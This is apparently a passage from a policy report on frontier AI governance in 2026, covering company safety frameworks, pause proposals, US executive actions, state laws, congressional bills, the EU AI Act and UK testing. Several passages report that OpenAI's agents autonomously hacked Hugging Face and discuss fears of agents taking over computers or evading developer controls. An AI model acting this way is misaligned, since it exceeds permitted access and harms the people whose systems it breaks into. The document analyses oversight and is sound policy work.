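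Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and at least 11 other companies have since published one. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI made the same promise, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). The White House accord later encouraged similar steps. However, government pressure may explain part of this spread, since the frameworks followed a summit that two governments organised.

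Reputation seems to work best for practices that burden a company far less than falling behind its competitors would. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford office space for a few evaluators, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it paused for a long time. In the deterrence condition, the penalty F for breaking a promise is some lost goodwill and perhaps some lost staff, while the gain G could be leadership of the industry. A company can reduce F further by rewriting the promise before it has to break it.

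Company promises do well on only one of the checklist's seven functions, updating the rules, and even there nothing ensures that the updates make anyone safer. They limit risk only partly, because developers set their own limits. They also provide only partial information and verification, because access depends on the developer's consent. They reach across borders only as far as companies choose to sign. They give officials no power to stop a model, and public bodies can penalize companies for breaking them only if a law makes them binding.

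### Company leaders ask for a slowdown

The heads of the leading companies now say that voluntary restraint is not enough. By early summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute found that every statement came with heavy conditions. Several companies, in countries including the US and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could check. None of the three offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

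The calls became more urgent in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei (2026) made the most detailed proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

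The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

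Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would keep supporting state legislation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed slower development and more cooperation. Some other technology leaders rejected the suggestion that their companies needed outside help to ensure safety.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition at home and abroad, the prospect of record-breaking share offerings, and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China stood in the way. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic listed its shares in November.

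The companies' motives are open to doubt. A slowdown that applies to everyone protects whoever is ahead, and Amodei says openly that coordination would give developers time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage. The institute's reviewers also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. But a self-interested proposal can still be good. In the race model, a rule that binds every team leaves each of them better off, so companies that sincerely wanted to be careful would ask for the same thing.

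At the end of November, Anthropic showed that a company can take small steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had allowed the company to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic's framework did not require these steps, so a grade based only on that document would not have reflected them.

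Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, and probably less in practice, because Anthropic's older models could continue the research in the meantime.

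Amodei describes the waiting period as a first small step and an experiment, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though other factors may have contributed to the rise. Amodei now wants legislation that would impose speed limits on all frontier developers. Without such a law, Anthropic can shorten or abandon its own waiting period at any time.

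## Checking the United States: informal federal control, state laws and pending bills

Only an act of Congress could bind every American developer to Amodei's speed limits, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Because most frontier companies are American, the lack of a federal law matters in other countries too. Yet in June 2026 the White House decided who could use some of the world's most capable models, without a statute written for that purpose. California and New York have passed their own laws, and three serious bills are pending in Congress.

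### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after cancelling a signing in May because he disliked the text. He said the country was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Industry critics had also objected to the draft. Earlier drafts set a 90-day period of early government access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the signed order shortened it to 30 days.

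The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
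3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may get the model even later. Just Security, a legal-affairs site, notes that the order does not expressly state what the 30 days are for. The order also doesn't say what officials should do if they find something alarming.

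The test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

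The NSA's double role is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and defence contracts, and do not depend on money from the developers. The paper also wants public criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can now tell why one power company qualifies and another does not.

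The administration finished the detailed framework in August but does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the hacking tests were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and criminals could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But the government could publish its procedures, such as who makes each decision and how a company can challenge it, without revealing any test questions.

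### Is it a licensing system?

The administration went beyond the voluntary process before setting it up. Within two weeks of signing the order, it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. The administration used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the controls forced both models out of public access. Presumably, a service with users worldwide can't quickly sort Americans from foreigners.

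The administration next pressed OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would start with entities vetted by the government.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The argument is that a company needs a licence in practice if it must get officials' agreement before selling a model. The Center for American Progress similarly calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner also asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI in London, which can test American models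 before release only if their developers agree.

The White House says the process is voluntary, and the order rules out using its framework to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can refuse to show its model to the NSA without violating the order. But after June, every company knew that the government could take a product off the market by other means, and few would want to risk making that more likely by refusing.

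The evidence that licensing exists in practice is strong for June but weaker for the months since, mostly because the framework is secret. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) still thought in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### Power without a statute

The one real advantage of informal power is speed. The administration acted against Fable and GPT-5.6 within a month, while Congress had spent years discussing AI. On the checklist, these actions are the best American evidence that officials can stop a release.

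Informal federal control is a poor way to prevent recklessness because nobody knows what a company has to do to avoid being stopped. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the government had done no preparatory work, had hired no experts and now ran an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) found that case-by-case intervention without clear rules had created major uncertainty for the industry.

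The deterrence condition can show why this uncertainty matters. So far it has assumed that only reckless companies risk a penalty. If officials sometimes block careful companies too, what counts is the difference between the two risks. Let p₁ be the chance of a penalty for a reckless company and p₂ the chance for a careful one. The penalty F then deters recklessness only if

(p₁ − p₂) × F > G.

Suppose a blocked release costs a company $2 billion, and cutting corners would gain it $500 million. If officials block 30% of reckless releases and 25% of careful ones, being careful saves the company only 5% of $2 billion on average, or $100 million. Cutting corners is still more profitable, and the company might do better to spend its money on lobbying than on safety. If better tests and clear criteria changed those rates to 60% and 5%, being careful would save $1.1 billion on average, more than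 cutting corners would gain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government can hold a power that companies fear and still get little safety from it.

Relying on this power has other problems. Export controls suit products that cross a border, and neither case in June showed that officials could stop a company from training a model or using it internally. A future president could drop the arrangement without asking Congress. A president could also use it against a company for political reasons, and a secret framework would make that hard to detect. No published evidence shows that this happened in June, but a law with written criteria and a right of appeal would make such misuse less likely.

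### The White House accord

The administration's other instrument is the White House accord of 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The four commitments, as described in the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) and by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cover:

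- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- oversight staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems
- an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work
- a committee of the company's board, which evaluates the internal and external auditors' reports.

Some companies were already doing parts of this. The accord set no dates and no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

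Trump then created a task force to oversee AI policy. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because, on the day of the accord, he also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), announced the order. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

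In early December, the force and the six companies agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

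The dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their reports go to the company's own board, and the published commitments do not require anyone to send them to the government, so a company could meet every deadline without officials learning anything new about its models.

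Listed American companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but a public body inspects those auditors, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord includes audits but neither of these safeguards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord relied too heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability and regulation that would change the race between companies.

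Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and according to its text, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

### What California and New York require

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are similar because New York's governor negotiated changes that brought its law closer to California's before signing it in December 2025.

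| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developers with the most duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
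| Who can seek fines | State attorney general | State attorney general |

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A leading AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which makes SB 53 one of the few rules anywhere that cover unreleased models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

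The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it does not forbid companies from taking such risks. Each company decides in its framework how much risk it will tolerate. It can later rewrite the framework to tolerate more, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without California's permission.

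The fines are small compared with what a company could gain by hiding a dangerous test result. If the gain were $500 million, then under the deterrence condition California would have to prove more than 500 separate violations to make hiding the result unprofitable, even if detection were certain. New York would have to prove 168. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

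The fines may still work for routine duties. Writing a report or telling the state about an incident usually costs a large company far less than $1 million, so it gains little by refusing. Breaking the law would also give journalists and investors a clear violation to cite. But the fines won't deter a company from hiding the truth when disclosing it would delay a valuable release, which is when regulators most need the information.

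New York has not yet had a chance to enforce its law. In California, private lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Duball, they allege a breach of the state's computer fraud law and cite SB 53's title in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. The suit tests California law in court, but that is different from the attorney general imposing a fine.

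Other states may follow. Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill by June, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

### The attempts to override state law

The administration has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has used money, lawsuits and pressure on Congress. A December 2025 order makes federal broadband funding depend on states not enforcing AI laws that the administration considers onerous, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2026). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Colorado law is not a frontier safety law, but a win could encourage challenges to other state AI laws.

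Only Congress can pass a general override of state laws, known as pre-emption. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development and to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

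In exchange, their draft, the Great American AI Act, included reporting duties similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act and added regular audits by independent companies under CAISI's supervision, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. But TensorFeed, an AI news site, argued that the draft would replace California's fine of $1 million per violation with unspecified penalties, weakening the country's strongest binding rules for three years.

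The draft also had opponents on the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By December the politics had changed so much that none of the three leading frontier bills would override stronger state laws. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January.

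### Three bills in Congress

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states, according to *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Two stronger proposals arrived within weeks of each other. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced an outline of theirs on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It became the draft SAFE AI Act. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the other, the MONITOR Act.

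All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
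| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, whose approval every covered release needs | The government |
| Safety standards | The government sets them, and models must meet them | Enforced through approval | No binding federal standards |
| Automated AI research | CAISI could limit the pace and require human oversight | No direct limit | No direct limit |

Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the government approves it. If the government instead has a power to block, a company can release its model unless the government acts in time. The difference is greatest when officials are overworked or the evidence is unclear, because a slow regulator delays releases under the first system and misses dangerous ones under the second. The MONITOR Act is closer to the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues wanted, but a cautious agency could also hold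 up releases more easily under it than under the other two.

The SAFE AI Act goes further, requiring tests before internal deployment as well as public release, so a developer could not use an untested model to build the next one. CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it puts into developing them. Together with the power to require "meaningful human oversight", this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These are the speed limits Amodei asked for, but enforcing a limit on capability growth would require measuring that growth accurately enough.

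Another strength of the draft is that it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A developer could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody at the company had told the agent to do it. Unlike a fixed fine, liability grows with the damage. If a release has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to others, the expected liability is $200 million, and tests that halved the risk would be worth up to $100 million to the company. Like other penalties, though, liability can come too late, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

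The timing is the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, the time horizon would grow about 20-fold if it doubled at the rate AISI estimates. Some delay is hard to avoid because a regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten it by introducing the simplest duties, such as reporting, first and allowing more time for limits on research.

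Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill of its own, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

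The draft's test depends mostly on the word "imminent", because an evaluator may be able to show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but not that anyone is about to. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, since the administration acted in June without any such test. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible, and they would at least replace secret criteria with written ones. But the draft would also override some state laws, and it fits poorly with Amodei's later request for speed limits.

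No bill is close to becoming law. Democrats will control Congress from January, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, but Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as the end of September. If he vetoed a bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him.

### The case against regulation

The administration's main argument is about China. Trump describes AI as a race with no "second place", and he promised in September never to "stifle the growth" of AI. According to Lawfare, the administration dropped the May order partly for fear that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. The administration itself then imposed something close to licensing.

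Some of this concern is justified. If rivals can match a frontier model within months, a month's delay uses up a noticeable part of the lead. Stratfor warned in June that restricting American models could help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. A foreign bank that has seen Washington cut off Fable has good reason to choose an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. But the concern applies mainly to sudden and unexplained export controls. Tests that run alongside a company's own would cause less delay, and foreign customers could plan around published rules.

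Others would let companies experiment and deal with harm when it appears. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, approvingly calls Trump's policy a "try-first" approach. That approach fits the order's instruction to prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. Punishing criminals is a sensible response to ordinary misuse, but it does much less about a model that escapes from its developer, because there may be no criminal to catch. It does nothing about a harm too large to repair.

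Defenders of this approach also object to punishing developers for their users' crimes. That objection is weaker against the SAFE AI Act, whose liability rule concerns a model's own unintended actions.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, raised a more practical objection, telling reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI. This is a good reason to leave technical details to a regulator, but a weak reason to have no statute.

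Finally, companies complain that dozens of different state laws would be expensive to follow. This complaint is stronger for laws on chatbots and automated decisions, where states have been much more active, than for laws on frontier safety. California's and New York's frontier safety laws use the same thresholds, and a company that can comply with one can comply with most of the other.

### The result for six functions

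Federal officials have shown that they can stop a release but have not published a rule for when they will, while the states have published rules but have no power to stop anything. Neither has fully achieved any of the six functions, and the accord does not change that, because companies can abandon it without penalty. The ratings exclude bills pending in Congress.

| Function | Federal executive | California and New York |
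|---|---|---|
| Limit risk | Absent: officials decide case by case, with no binding standard | Partial: large developers must follow limits that they set themselves |
| Get information | Partial: developers can choose to share models before release | Partial: incident reports are compulsory and whistleblowers have protection, but developers need not report every dangerous test result |
| Verify | Partial: officials test models for hacking if developers consent | Absent: officials have no routine right to inspect models |
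| Stop | Partial: the government has restricted releases within weeks, but has not shown that it can halt training or internal deployment | Absent |
| Penalise | Partial: losing access to the market is expensive, but the risk depends too little on how careful a company is | Partial: fines are far smaller than the possible gain |
| Update the rules | Partial: officials can change the framework quickly, but in secret | Partial: California reviews its definitions every year, but legislators must approve changes |

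## Checking the European Union and the United Kingdom: legal powers and technical expertise

European Union law lets officials require a company to take a frontier model off the market, a power that neither Congress nor California has created. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, but its AISI has much of the technical expertise the EU lacks, and AISI staff often test new models before the public can use them.

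### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition, which requires the risk to come specifically from the abilities of the most capable models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on a model.

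That definition would be hard to apply quickly, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that stays below it but is just as capable. The power to add models is useful because training keeps becoming more efficient.

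The EU rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies with headquarters outside the EU, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

### What a provider has to do

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training starts.

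Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the main duties that follow. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

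These duties continue after release. They began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the compliance site compliancehub.wiki. The extra time matters little for prevention because none of those older models is still near the frontier.

Article 55 does not specify which dangerous abilities a provider must look for or how much risk may remain afterwards. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

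### The Code of Practice

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the small number of companies with systemic-risk models need the safety chapter, according to the Commission's description, which the law firm Sidley reproduces. It adds several things to the Act:

- Companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
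- Each company writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office.
- Before releasing a model, the company prepares a report for the Office on the model's risks and safeguards. It can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it has good reason and supplies an interim version.
- Outside evaluators test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.
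- The first report of a serious incident is due within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and 10 days for a death.

Signatories also promise to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed the Code, so this promise still applied when, in February 2026, the company dropped its own promise to pause. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, which is also the main weakness of California's SB 53. The EU rule is still somewhat stronger, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as follow their own policies. The AI Office could therefore argue that a company with reckless criteria had broken the law. To win that argument, it would need staff who understand the evidence as well as the company does.

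Signing the Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Under *Article 55*, a company that has a systemic-risk model and follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

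By June 2026, Mistral had still not published the safety framework it voluntarily promised in Seoul. If it has a model above the threshold, the Code also commits it to writing a framework and giving it to a regulator, even if the public never sees the document.

### How the AI Office can intervene

The AI Office's powers increase in three steps, which Christoph sets out:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information, such as technical descriptions and test reports.
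2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access, including to source code. It may do this if the documents are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

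Before the second and third steps, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials settle many cases in a similar way.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. In the 2024 text, the same maximum applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives the maximum for those two cases as 1%, but that figure comes from Article 99, which deals with misleading answers to national authorities. If the maximum fine for withholding information were only a third of that for a proven violation, a company with a violation to hide would often be better off withholding the information.

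Suppose again that a company would gain €500 million by skipping tests. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion, so if the Commission imposed the full fine, a chance of punishment above about 6% would meet the deterrence condition. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could lose only €300 million, so even certain punishment would not deter it. The full fine would exceed the gain only for a company with a turnover above €16.7 billion.

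The fine is therefore weakest against a fast-growing company whose turnover last year was small compared with what it hopes to earn by winning the race. Withdrawal from the European market would threaten such a company more, because it would remove part of those future earnings. Withdrawal would be much less effective against an open-weight model.

### Dialogue first

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By then the AI Office had spent a year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risk. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, called these dialogues "a first tool of choice". It said they would continue after August and, if anything, intensify, and that the Office might use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

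Starting this way lets officials learn how the companies work, and lets a company correct a bad test in weeks instead of contesting a decision in court for years. The Act also requires the Commission to keep what it learns confidential, so its questions should not fuel a race between companies. But outsiders can't easily tell a dialogue that fixed a problem from one in which officials gave up.

Christoph compares the Office's position with the first months of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined nobody in these cases during the first year, but Christoph thinks companies began to take the law more seriously. The Commission has also used the platform law against generative AI, opening an investigation into X in January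 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

That record is some evidence that the Commission will confront large American companies. It is weaker evidence that the Commission can act fast enough on AI. A platform accused of poor moderation can keep operating while lawyers exchange documents for a year, but a model that can break into computer networks might do its worst damage in that time. Christoph also points out that the platform team had more staff and years of experience enforcing competition law.

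### Do the duties reach training and internal deployment?

The Act can be read either way on whether it covers models before they reach the market. Providers must notify the Commission about models still in development, and Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. Under the Code, companies also assess risks throughout a model's life. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

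According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, a company's own model can count as being on the market if the company builds it into a product that it sells. The model does not count if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with the model. If it sells the model in Europe soon after training, the AI Office receives notice during development and can later ask what precautions the company took. If the company first spends six months using the model to write its own software, it could argue that the model was still a research prototype. The Office could reply that Article 55 covers development. The Office has the better argument if the company always intended to release the model, but it might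 have to wait until release to enforce the article.

The law is weakest when a company never sells a model but uses it to build the next one. Such a model could be doing most of the company's AI research. The Office could argue that the unsold model was essential to a product on the market, but the company would have a strong reply that a research tool is not part of the product. The proposed American SAFE AI Act would address this case more directly by requiring tests before internal deployment.

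The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act leave the gap in place. Even the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent applies to putting them on the market, putting them into service or using them. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that providers may still develop the technical capability.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps employers choose staff, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

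The delay did not weaken the duties of frontier developers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, found that they rolled back nothing already in force. The new bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One regulator can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it. The Office gained similar responsibility for AI within very large online platforms and search engines, which adds to the workload of a small staff.

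According to the regulation's preamble, the deadline was delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies had no agreed way to show that they had met the legal requirements. Any country that passes a law before working out the details could face the same problem.

The ban on sexual images shows how lawmakers can write a limit that goes out of date more slowly. It covers systems intended to produce such images, as well as other systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm, so the standard can rise without a new law. Lawmakers could use the same wording for help with biological weapons, but compliance would be much harder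 to test. An inspector can see that a chatbot has produced a forbidden image but cannot safely check whether a recipe for a pathogen works.

### Access by agreement

In Britain, developers decide which models AISI may test before release, and when. According to Westminster Brief, the government told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the few organisations in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos.

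Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has used this access to find dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before deployment. Other national institutes, including the American one, use its open-source testing software. A developer that learns of a weakness before release can fix it while that is still easier to do, and neither side needs to go to court.

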